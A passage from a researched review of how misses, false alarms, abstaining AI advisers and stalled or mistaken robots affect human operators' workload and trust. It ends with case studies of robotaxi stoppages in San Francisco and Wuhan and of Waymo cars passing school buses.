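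Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more harmful overall than misses. The evidence for this is good on the gauge task, even with only seven or eight students per group. The students did not rate their workload, so tracking error is the only indication of how much attention each aid left for other work, and it did not differ significantly between false alarms and misses (p > 0.10).

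An earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens (2006) had similar results. Pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints and searched for targets while an alarm monitored four gauges. More misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. Dixon and colleagues designed the student experiment partly because the measures in the experiment with pilots were too insensitive to be conclusive. They also made the gauge harder to read, since the pilots' gauges had green and red zones that took hardly any thought to interpret.

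### Where pilots looked

Tracking error is only indirect evidence that people were looking elsewhere. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of 39 student pilots flying a similar drone simulation. Each pilot faced ten gauge failures. One faulty alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The last two rows of the table cover the times when a gauge failed while the pilot was inspecting a target through the drone's camera.

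| Average result | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the camera view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy (seconds) | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent about 11 seconds of every minute looking at the gauges, compared with 8 seconds for pilots with no alarm, so an aid meant to reduce this work increased it. They did this extra checking throughout the flight, including the long stretches when nothing was wrong, because they could not tell whether a silent alarm was correct or had missed a problem.

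False alarms delayed pilots' responses. Busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, only slightly less than the 19 seconds that pilots with no alarm took after a failure. They then spent about another 7 seconds checking the readings before they responded. Pilots who got false alarms also looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm, so the alarm did not save them much monitoring.

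Busy drone pilots also detected far fewer failures with either faulty alarm than with no alarm. The worst agent in the missile game had a similar effect. False alarms reduced the busy pilots' detection more than misses did (p = 0.04), but when the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure.

### Why false alarms make people doubt silence

It is odd that false alarms should lead people to watch a gauge while the alarm is quiet. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the alarms may instead have been disruptive, since the false-alarm aid sounded 72 times and the miss-prone aid only 8. But tracking got worse in the seconds before each alarm, and at least 18 seconds of the trial remained after one, so the disruption from one alarm would have had to last well into the next trial to explain this.

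They also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, but doubt it because responses were slow. This explanation may be more plausible than they think. The false-alarm aid sounded in 90% of trials and was right only slightly more than half the time, so students knew they would probably have to judge the gauge within seconds. Reading the new permitted range in advance was sensible, and it could have harmed tracking even if students trusted the alarm's silence as much as before.

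They also suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and lead people to think of the aid as generally unreliable. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making the two errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red light signaled a threat or a green light signaled none, and after each decision the students learned whether they had been right.

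Wiczorek and colleagues measured how far each light shifted a student's threshold for reporting a threat, c, from its level when there were no lights:

Compliance = c without lights − c after a red light

Reliance = c after a green light − c without lights

A student who ignored the lights would score zero on both compliance and reliance. Compliance was much the same whether green lights were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance depended heavily on the red lights. With green lights right 90% of the time, students relied on them when red lights were right 95% of the time, but this reliance disappeared when red lights were right only 75% of the time (p = 0.004).

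Visibility alone therefore can't explain the effect. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear overlooking a threat more than reporting one that isn't there, so any doubt about an aid makes them less willing to refrain from acting. A similar effect with agents is plausible. After a robot goes to the wrong ward a few times, a nurse may stop believing its report that it has delivered everything.

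### When extra false alarms are worth having

Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion about false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. The warning system was right 75% of the time in both experiments. For 80 aircraft, the simple on-off alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, pilots complied less, but their accuracy and their performance on the cursor task improved.

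The size of the change probably explains much of the disagreement.

| Comparison | Number of alarms | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Wickens and Colcombe, equal errors | 46 | 22% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, mostly false alarms | 58 | 28% |
| Dixon and colleagues, misses only | 8 | 0% |
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 72 | 44% |

Wickens and Colcombe's pilots received only a quarter more alarms, nearly three-quarters of the alarms were still true, and the aid missed 4 conflicts instead of 10. Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, compared an alarm that rarely sounded with one that sounded almost constantly. A few extra false alarms can be worth accepting to reduce misses, but less so as true alarms become a smaller share of the total. Wickens and Colcombe also compared separate experiments and never tested an alarm that mostly missed, so their conclusion that miss-prone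 systems are harmful goes somewhat beyond what their design can show.

In *Type of automation failure*, a Georgia Institute of Technology thesis, Johnson (2004) found that false alarms lowered trust in a decision aid significantly more than misses did. Participants also often underestimated the aid's reliability. Older and younger adults who experienced the same type of error trusted the aid about equally but relied on it to different degrees, which Johnson attributes to differences in perceived workload.

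Johnson's result and Violette and colleagues' robot study are both consistent with the idea that trust falls most after failures that people notice, whether or not the machine was active. The two seem to conflict because a freeze in the robot study lowered people's bets more than the average mistake did. But people can't overlook a frozen arm in a short video the way they can overlook a miss. The freeze is therefore closer to a false alarm in how easily people notice it, while the thermos that many viewers took for a bottle is closer to a miss.

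### AI advisers that decline to answer

Developers can now build AI advisers that withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare people's reactions to abstention, wrong answers and advice given every time.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. When an AI prediction was likely to do harm, about half of the clinicians saw it anyway. The others saw the words "the model defers to you" in its place, alongside any predictions that the system did not withhold. The table covers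 only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

| Result | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

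Withholding the prediction prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment but not the rise in omitted treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that clinicians took the deferral to mean that the condition was absent. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may still have interpreted a declared abstention as they would an alarm's silence. Omitted treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, so familiarity may help. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

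Clinicians found the cases hardest when the AI abstained. The difference from seeing a wrong prediction was only 0.07 on a four-point scale, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference. It fits the idea that a wrong answer can make a task feel easier than no answer does, even while making the result worse.

Wrong answers may also remove people's doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment in which 876 people answered questions with or without automatically displayed AI advice. When the advice appeared, the share of questions on which people withheld judgment fell by about 33 percentage points. Their accuracy fell by about 20 points when nothing was at stake. Stakes reduced that drop to about 13 points but did not make people noticeably more willing to admit that they didn't know.

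An adviser can also create work by giving correct but unnecessary answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. The other knew that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available". The advice was always sound, but on two decisions the AI advised the first group to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen well.

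Among the people who considered themselves most expert, abstention lowered the reported mental burden from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. For everyone else it stayed at 2.81. With abstention, the self-rated experts also accepted later advice 53% of the time instead of 38%, while the others accepted it 68% of the time instead of 73%. Missing output can mean less work for confident people because they have nothing to check against their own opinion, but less confident people still have to make the decision without help.

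Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts were more willing to take advice because their burden was lower, but they estimate that this explains only 2.3 percentage points of a difference of about 15. The rest of the effect looks negligible in their model, but the model assumes that this remaining effect was the same for experts and non-experts, whose acceptance moved in opposite directions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drop in burden than for its role in changing behaviour.

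Users may dislike an AI's refusal to answer even when it would protect them from a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were true, some were false, and for most participants a few were refusals. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction about 1.9 points higher for answers than for refusals, but only about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones. Even false answers therefore scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals.

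Participants rated false answers as less accurate on average, by about 0.8 points. Many may not have recognized a particular answer as false, so the results don't show that they knowingly preferred falsehoods. They also didn't need the answers for anything and faced no consequences for believing a wrong one. Refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so a system that abstains can't count on users to give it credit for caution.

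In all of the experiments on abstention, the AI displayed a message when it had no answer, so they provide little evidence about an adviser that leaves a blank. That case is closer to the process-control experiment, where the advice disappeared. A user who sees a blank has to decide whether the system is still working, has nothing to report or has broken down. A message removes most of that uncertainty, but it can also cause a misunderstanding, as the clinicians' omitted treatments show.

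### From advice to action

Both kinds of failure should burden an operator more when the automation acts than when it only advises. Wrong advice has no effect until a person follows it, so the person can still reject it. A robot that makes a mistake has already acted, and its operator has to catch the mistake in progress or repair the result. When advice is missing, the person has to decide without it and then do a task that was already theirs. When an agent stops, the operator may have to take over the physical work too. Wickens and colleagues' ranking of wrong advice above missing advice therefore can't be assumed to apply to agents, because the added burden could be larger for either kind of failure.

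The findings about attention are more likely to hold. If a hospital robot sometimes stalls without alerting anyone, the nurse has reason to keep checking on it even on days when it never stalls, as the drone pilots kept checking their gauges. The work this takes depends on the display. A glance at a map with moving dots might be enough for a robot, while the students had to compare a gauge with a new range every 30 seconds. Checking for mistakes is also necessary and usually takes longer than a glance.

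Automation bias probably shows up as a failure to intervene. An operator who sees a robot drive off without pausing may assume that it is going to the right ward, particularly if it has been right all week. This would keep the operator's workload low until the error was discovered. Workload ratings collected immediately after a mistake therefore need careful interpretation, since the operators who noticed nothing would report the least work.

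False alarms correspond most closely to unnecessary requests for help. Suppose a robot stops and calls the nurse whenever it is unsure, and many of the calls are needless. Each call takes some of the nurse's time, and the drone pilots' delays suggest that the nurse may also become slower to answer the calls that matter. The robot would then stand still for longer each time it needed help, so a history of needless calls could lengthen its lapses even if it stopped no more often.

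Clinicians may also misunderstand an agent that reports part of a job as undone. If a robot completes nine deliveries and lists the tenth as "deferred to staff", a busy nurse might see nine successes and assume that a colleague has dealt with the last one. A message such as "Bed 12 has not received its medicine" would make that assumption less likely.

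## Experiments on announcing, explaining and repairing a failure

A message such as "Bed 12 has not received its medicine" tells the nurse about a robot's failure but doesn't undo it. By keeping the failure the same and varying what the robot communicates, researchers can separate the harm caused by the failure itself from the harm caused by not knowing about it. A good message should remove most of the harm if it comes mainly from not knowing what has happened, but should make little difference if it comes from the failure itself.

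Most of this research measures trust or satisfaction, not workload, so it is better evidence about what people think of an agent after a failure than about whether a message about the failure saves them effort.

### Signals while an agent is stopped

One experiment used a robot arm that took ten seconds to respond to a spoken command. Thirty-six people watched the arm on a monitor and asked it to put a can into one of three boxes, and an experimenter played the matching video. During the delay, the arm showed a progress bar and beeped, tapped its fingers on the table with an "um", or gave no signal. Every participant saw all three versions.

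| Average rating (higher is better) | Progress bar | Tapping and "um" | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the arm's state | 5.30 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| Perceived speed | 4.22 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| Quality of the service | 5.44 | 4.56 | 4.55 |

The progress bar scored significantly higher than the other two versions on all three ratings, although it did not shorten the delay. The tapping was not significantly better than no signal. It did especially badly with the half of participants whose command was trivial ("put the can in box A"). The researchers suspect that the tapping made the robot look as if it was putting off a job it could have done at once. Players of the missile game may have suspected something similar of the agent that stopped without explanation.

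In a second experiment, 36 other people chatted with the arm about the weather. Both signals now made the arm seem faster than silence did, and the two did not differ significantly. *Wait for It* (2026), which is about language-model agents in virtual reality, cites a study in which gestures and speech made delays of up to 6.5 seconds easier to tolerate than machine-like signals did. The best signal probably depends on whether people are talking with the agent or waiting for it to finish a job, so the progress bar seems the better choice for a delivery robot.

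Silence also created work, because most people in both experiments did not realize that the arm was processing their request. They asked the experimenter whether they should repeat it, or concluded that the robot had broken. A signal could save an operator from repeating commands and investigating needlessly, but the researchers did not measure effort.

A signal can be too vague to help. In *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a display showed which of several simulated robots were processing a spoken instruction, but not how long they would take. Participants still complained about the wait, and some kept talking before the robots had replied.

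The robot arm's delay always lasted ten seconds, so its progress bar could be accurate. A stalled robot often cannot estimate when it will move again, and a misleading signal could make matters worse. The researcher Nah found that people waited three times as long for a web page when they saw a progress bar. Waiting longer is useful if the page is about to load, but it prolongs the lapse if an agent has crashed while its bar is still moving.

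Operators also cannot rely on a crashed agent to report its own crash. A screen at the nurses' station that turns red after ten seconds without a signal from the robot would still work if the robot's software failed completely.

### An explanation after a freeze

*Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an explanation can repair trust after a robot's freeze ends. People at a Portuguese university solved three tangram puzzles on a touchscreen, taking turns with a small humanoid robot. Midway through the third puzzle, the robot stuttered while announcing its turn and then froze for 50 seconds.

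After the freeze, the game either continued from the same point or restarted from the beginning. In each case, the robot either blamed a failure in its speech module or gave no explanation. The table shows the average trust scores, out of 100 on a questionnaire, for the four groups that saw the freeze. A control group whose robot never froze averaged 90.9.

| After the freeze | Game continued | Game restarted |
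|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 88.9 | 81.4 |
| No explanation | 82.6 | 84.8 |

When the game continued, the explanation raised trust by 6.3 points (p = 0.033), about three-quarters of the 8.3-point gap between the unexplained freeze and the control group. When the game restarted, trust was 3.3 points lower with the explanation than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.473).

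Not knowing why the game froze seems to have caused most of the loss of trust when people lost only time, but knowing the cause didn't help when they also lost their progress. Each group had only 18 to 22 people. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 12 points for the explanation's benefit when the game continued, so the explanation may have repaired much less than three-quarters of the damage.

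Correia and colleagues suggest that an explanation alone is too weak a response to a serious loss. The content of the explanation may also have been a problem, since a faulty speech module explains a stutter but not why a half-finished puzzle has disappeared. People who had to start again might have preferred to hear whether the game would now save their progress.

The trust score may understate the harm done by the freeze because it leaves out two of the qualities that a freeze most obviously calls into question. Correia and colleagues removed the items "dependable" and "predictable" from the questionnaire because people's answers to them did not fit with the rest.

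The explanation also came too late to affect what participants did during the 50-second freeze, and could only affect how they felt about it afterwards. One participant left the room to get help as soon as the robot stopped, and Correia and colleagues excluded this person for missing what happened next. In a study of workload, that trip would have counted as a result. An announcement at the start of the freeze might have prevented it.

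### Apologies for wrong actions

In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) define an apology as an expression of remorse with an explicit or implicit admission of guilt. A denial rejects the blame and points to an outside cause.

In the master's thesis *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (University of Oklahoma), Zhang (2021) doubts that robots should follow Marinaccio and colleagues' scheme, under which a robot would, for example, deny a slip. Marinaccio and colleagues assume that people judge a failure by its hidden cause, but a robot's users mostly see only its output. Users also seldom think of a machine as dishonest, so Zhang expects them to take almost any failure as a sign of incompetence, for which an apology is the better response.

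To test this, Zhang showed 291 students videos of a humanoid robot answering questions about a prescription. The robot gave a relevant but wrong answer, an irrelevant response, or no response, which is a lapse. It then apologized and took the blame, apologized but blamed something else, denied responsibility, or made no attempt at repair. There were thirteen videos, including one without a failure, and each student watched three.

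In the journal article of the same title, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) report no significant difference in trust between types of failure. Denial worked less well than either an apology that took the blame or no attempt at repair, which counts against programming a robot to deny its failures. Another online experiment, with 1,027 observations, also favoured the apology that took the blame, but found that relevant but wrong answers did the most damage. Violette and colleagues' betting study tended towards the opposite result, perhaps because a wrong answer about a prescription is no help even when it is relevant.

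Tabatabaei and colleagues compared ways of acknowledging different failures when people had a task to do. In some conditions, their tangram robot ignored its failures. In others, it apologized vaguely, saying that something might have gone wrong and adding, "If any fixes are needed, please make them." In the rest, it named the failure and apologized, and it also corrected a misplaced triangle or a failed grasp itself.

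People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, particularly after wrong placements and failed grasps. Acknowledging a freeze made less difference, probably because the robot had already recovered by itself. The specific apology came with a repair, so its effect can't be attributed to the words alone. But the vague apology also raised ratings, even though the robot repaired nothing.

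The vague apology may still have increased people's workload. A participant who hears that something might be wrong has to inspect the puzzle, find any error and correct it. After a freeze there is nothing to find, so the search is wasted. Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence, which could both rise even while the person was doing more of the robot's work.

Politeness did not raise median trust in robots that made errors. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), 30 engineering students arranged coloured cubes that a robot arm brought them, and 29 others guided a mobile robot through a maze to collect letters. The polite robots greeted people and let them choose the next cube or room, while the strict ones did neither. With the arm, median trust was 5 out of 5 for both correct versions, 2.5 for the strict version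 that made errors and 1.25 for the polite version that made errors. With the mobile robot, median trust was 5 for the correct and polite version and 4 for the other three.

The difference between the two faulty arms was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that politeness makes errors worse. Their errors also differed, and people may have reacted to the worse error rather than to the politeness. The polite arm let a person press a black button and then brought a red cube, which contradicted a direct command. The strict arm offered no choice and brought the cubes in an awkward order. The experiment also doesn't test repair, because the politeness was fixed text on a screen, with no apology after an error.

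What an agent says can also create expectations it can't meet. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) reports that when a robot promised to improve and then failed again, trust fell more than it did after a general apology. A robot whose wheel keeps jamming should not promise that the jamming will stop. If the fault is gone, a few successful trips may restore trust without the robot saying anything, as later successes did in the betting study.

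### Asking a person for specific help

An agent that can't finish a step may be able to ask for what it needs. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) describes a joint task in which the robot states what would resolve the failure, so that the person and the robot can still finish it together. If the person only has to free a wheel before the robot completes the delivery, they do much less work than they would by taking over the whole job.

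In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured how hard people worked to carry out such requests. In their browser game, one person wrote a request on the robot's behalf, and others, who could not ask questions, tried to fulfil it. The request could be to drive the robot to a hidden goal, connect two of its parts, fetch an object from a building, or find the robot and then connect its parts.

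The game's "experts" saw useful information on the screen, such as the names of the parts, and its "novices" did not. The labels do not reflect people's experience, and the novices were slightly more familiar with robots on average.

For the 321 requests that went to both groups, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%. TLX scores averaged 37.7 for experts and 47.4 for novices (p < 0.0001), and novices gave higher ratings on all six scales. The 9.7-point gap is about twice the gap between mistakes and lapses in the missile game. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the information a helper has may well affect workload as much as the kind of failure does.

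In the task of connecting two parts, a request could fail because novices could not match the parts' invented names, such as "Vornak", to anything on their screens.

| How the request identified the parts | Requests | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| By name and appearance | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| By appearance only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

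A robot's message that it has a "drive unit fault" may give a technician all the information they need but be useless to a nurse. "A cable is caught under my back left wheel" would be useful to both. In a follow-up with 70 people, language models wrote the requests, but experts still succeeded more often than novices (73.9% vs. 57.5%).

People who found a request clearer also tended to report less workload, with rank correlations of −0.68 for novices and −0.60 for experts. This doesn't prove that clearer wording would reduce workload. Someone who fails at a task may blame the request and also rate the task as hard, especially since one of the six TLX ratings is about the person's own success. Some of the ratings may also have been careless, since 206 of the 556 completed questionnaires in the follow-up had all six workload items at their starting midpoint.

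The experiment can't show that asking for help reduces effort, because everyone received a request. Nobody had to find a silent, broken robot and work out what was wrong. In the game, a person who received a request had to carry out the recovery, and also had to work out any necessary information that the request left out.

A clear request saves time for a nurse responsible for the delivery, who would have had to notice, diagnose and deal with the stall anyway. If the request goes to a passing visitor instead, all of the work is extra.

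### Different messages for stopped and wrong agents

The operator of a stopped agent needs to know that it has stopped and the state of the task. A useful message from the hospital robot might be: "Stopped outside lift 2. Ward 4's medicine is still in the drawer. I will not restart without help." From the last sentence, the nurse knows that waiting will not get the robot moving again. The message can omit the cause unless it changes what the nurse should do, although Correia and colleagues' results suggest that including it could help preserve trust.

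A robot can display its destination, such as "Going to ward 6", before it leaves, so that a person can correct a wrong one with one tap on a screen. This works even when the robot hasn't detected the error and so can't report it. The same kind of display would have shown Kumar and colleagues' participants that the arm was about to fetch a red cube after they had pressed the black button.

Reading previews also takes effort. If a robot makes 60 trips, three of them to the wrong ward, and a nurse spends one second reading each destination, the nurse spends 60 seconds to prevent three errors. The previews then save time only if an error would take more than 20 seconds to fix. A wrong delivery that leads to a twenty-minute trip to the pharmacy takes much longer than that, but a misplaced puzzle piece may not. If the nurse would otherwise check afterwards where the robot went, reading the preview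 replaces that check and adds little work. The larger risk is that the nurse stops reading the previews after fifty correct destinations.

The evidence for these recommendations is uneven, and almost none of it concerns workload.

| Recommendation | Evidence on trust or satisfaction | Evidence on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the agent is busy or stopped | A progress bar raised satisfaction during ten-second delays | Not measured |
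| Explain a freeze afterwards | Trust was higher if no progress was lost | Not measured |
| Acknowledge a wrong action | Trust was higher in a tangram game | Not measured |
| Describe the help needed in plain terms | Not compared with a failure without a request | Lower when people found the request clearer, but cause unproven |
| Show a choice before acting on it | Not tested in these experiments | Not tested in these experiments |

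Researchers could expose the same people to four agent failures: a silent stop, an announced stop, a wrong choice without warning and a wrong choice with a preview. Participants would rate their workload on the TLX after each. The announced stop could use the timing from the firefighting game in *When Robots Say No* (2025), where a robot teammate sends its message at the moment it withholds help and returns after 30 seconds. Participants would also need a second task to occupy them, since people who are already watching an agent have little to gain from an announcement that it has stopped.

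## Deployed systems: stalled vehicles and software agents that halt

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, already announce many of their stops. When one can't decide what to do, it typically halts and sends a question to an office where a few people answer questions from many cars. Cases from city streets show things that an experiment with 24 players can't, such as what happens when hundreds of agents need help on the same evening and who suffers as a result.

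These cases don't allow a fair comparison of mistakes and lapses, though. Daronnat made sure that the missile game's faulty agents hit about the same share of missiles, but nobody has similarly matched robotaxis that stall with robotaxis that choose wrongly. The records are also uneven, because a company's computers log every long stop, while a wrong choice usually enters the record only if somebody sees it. None of the accounts measures the workload or trust of the remote staff, who are the operators here, and the published figures show at best how much attention the cars needed.

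### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

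Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars coped for several hours after the first traffic lights failed around noon. At about 5 pm the number of questions rose well above normal and answers took longer, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

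The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals in its account of a March 2026 city hearing. That fits Waymo's figures, since 63 / 1,593 = 4.0%. But the SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. It seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars, since each car stopped about twice on average.

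Waymo points out that even the figure of 1,593 includes cars held up by congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so it is not a count of lapses alone. Waymo has an interest in making the number look less serious, but the objection is reasonable, because a car stuck behind a stalled one also stands still for two minutes without having failed.

The stops add up to at least 1,593 × 2 minutes, or 53 hours of standing time. Staff may have spent much less time on them, and the few retrievals may have taken up most of the staff's time. If each of the 1,530 other stops needed a 30-second answer and each of the 63 retrievals took one worker 30 minutes, the answers would take about 13 hours and the retrievals more than 31.

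People outside the company had to do some of the work. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and at least once emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold. The SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

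### How the questions became a queue

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. The staff respond to questions from the cars rather than watching them drive, and a car can reject their advice.

This demands little attention in an ordinary week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides. That is at most 1.8 minutes of remote staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for a question.

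An average like this is of little use when many cars ask at once. If all 3,000 cars sent a question that took 30 seconds to answer, the last of them would wait about 21 minutes. A real surge builds up more gradually, but it can lead to similar waits. Suppose that ten people cover a city and each answers two questions a minute, so that together they answer 20. If 15 questions arrive each minute, most cars get a quick answer. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge in San Francisco and the suspension of service, the result would be:

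Cars waiting = (25 − 20) × 55 = 275

Wait for the newest car = 275 / 20 = 13.75 minutes

This is the waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell added to the fan-out formula. Here it comes entirely from the queue, because every car has reported that it needs help. The questions have not become harder, nor the staff slower.

This calculation leaves out two effects. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue grows more slowly, but the car also blocks those behind it. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in pictures from that Saturday were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately could waste answers on cars that have no room to move.

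The same event can also cut the connection to the people who are supposed to help. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies said their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection by moving to a safe position, typically the side of the road, and stopping there.

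The Voice of San Francisco quotes a supervisor at the city hearing asking how Waymo could justify relying on staff in the Philippines in an emergency. Distance probably mattered little on the evening the vehicles stalled, when too few staff were free to answer, wherever they were based. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, and a two-minute stop is nearly 500 times as long as the longer delay.

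Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars had trouble. The queue arithmetic supports him. In the invented example, taking the cars off the road after ten minutes would leave 50 waiting instead of 275.

Waymo has since added an alert for spikes in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions. One person can now, in effect, answer a question for many cars at once, which should shorten a queue much more than a few extra staff would.

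All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so it is unknown how close those staff come to their limit on a normal day.

### Halts that an answer can't end

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction". AP (2026) describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and finally got out alone.

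Other reports describe the same lack of information. A rider who spoke to Insurance Journal (2026) made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before reaching customer service. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose app kept showing the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice message gave a "network issue" as the cause.

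Passengers stranded on a ring road had to choose between sitting in a stationary car and walking through fast traffic, and some were afraid to get out. A false promise of help in five minutes may be worse for them than no estimate, because it encourages them to stay in the car. Videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of some of the stationary cars.

The San Francisco cars that were waiting for confirmation had paused deliberately, and they stayed stopped for a long time because no answer came. In Wuhan, a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the authorities and company staff had to go to the scene. Waymo's cars have since stopped for other reasons. Some ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, Waymo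 paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

| Stoppage | Why cars stopped | What could get a car moving |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Many were waiting for confirmation | Often just an answer |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Suspected system failure | A repair to the system, or staff at the car |
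| San Francisco, July 2026 | Empty batteries | A charge or a tow |
| San Francisco, November 2026 | Flooded streets | A passable route or a tow |

To end such a stop, the company's staff might need anything from a few seconds at a screen to a trip across a jammed city.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so. They often slowed or stopped at first and then drove past, so the error was a wrong choice rather than a failure to act.

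People outside Waymo can discover its cars' mistakes even if nobody at the company notices them. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers, lists 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for about eight hours each school day, in the morning and the afternoon, until it fixed the problem.

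Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry the following November into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo considered it complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations that go unnoticed don't lead to citations.

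One of the later cases involved a person's error as well as the car's. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

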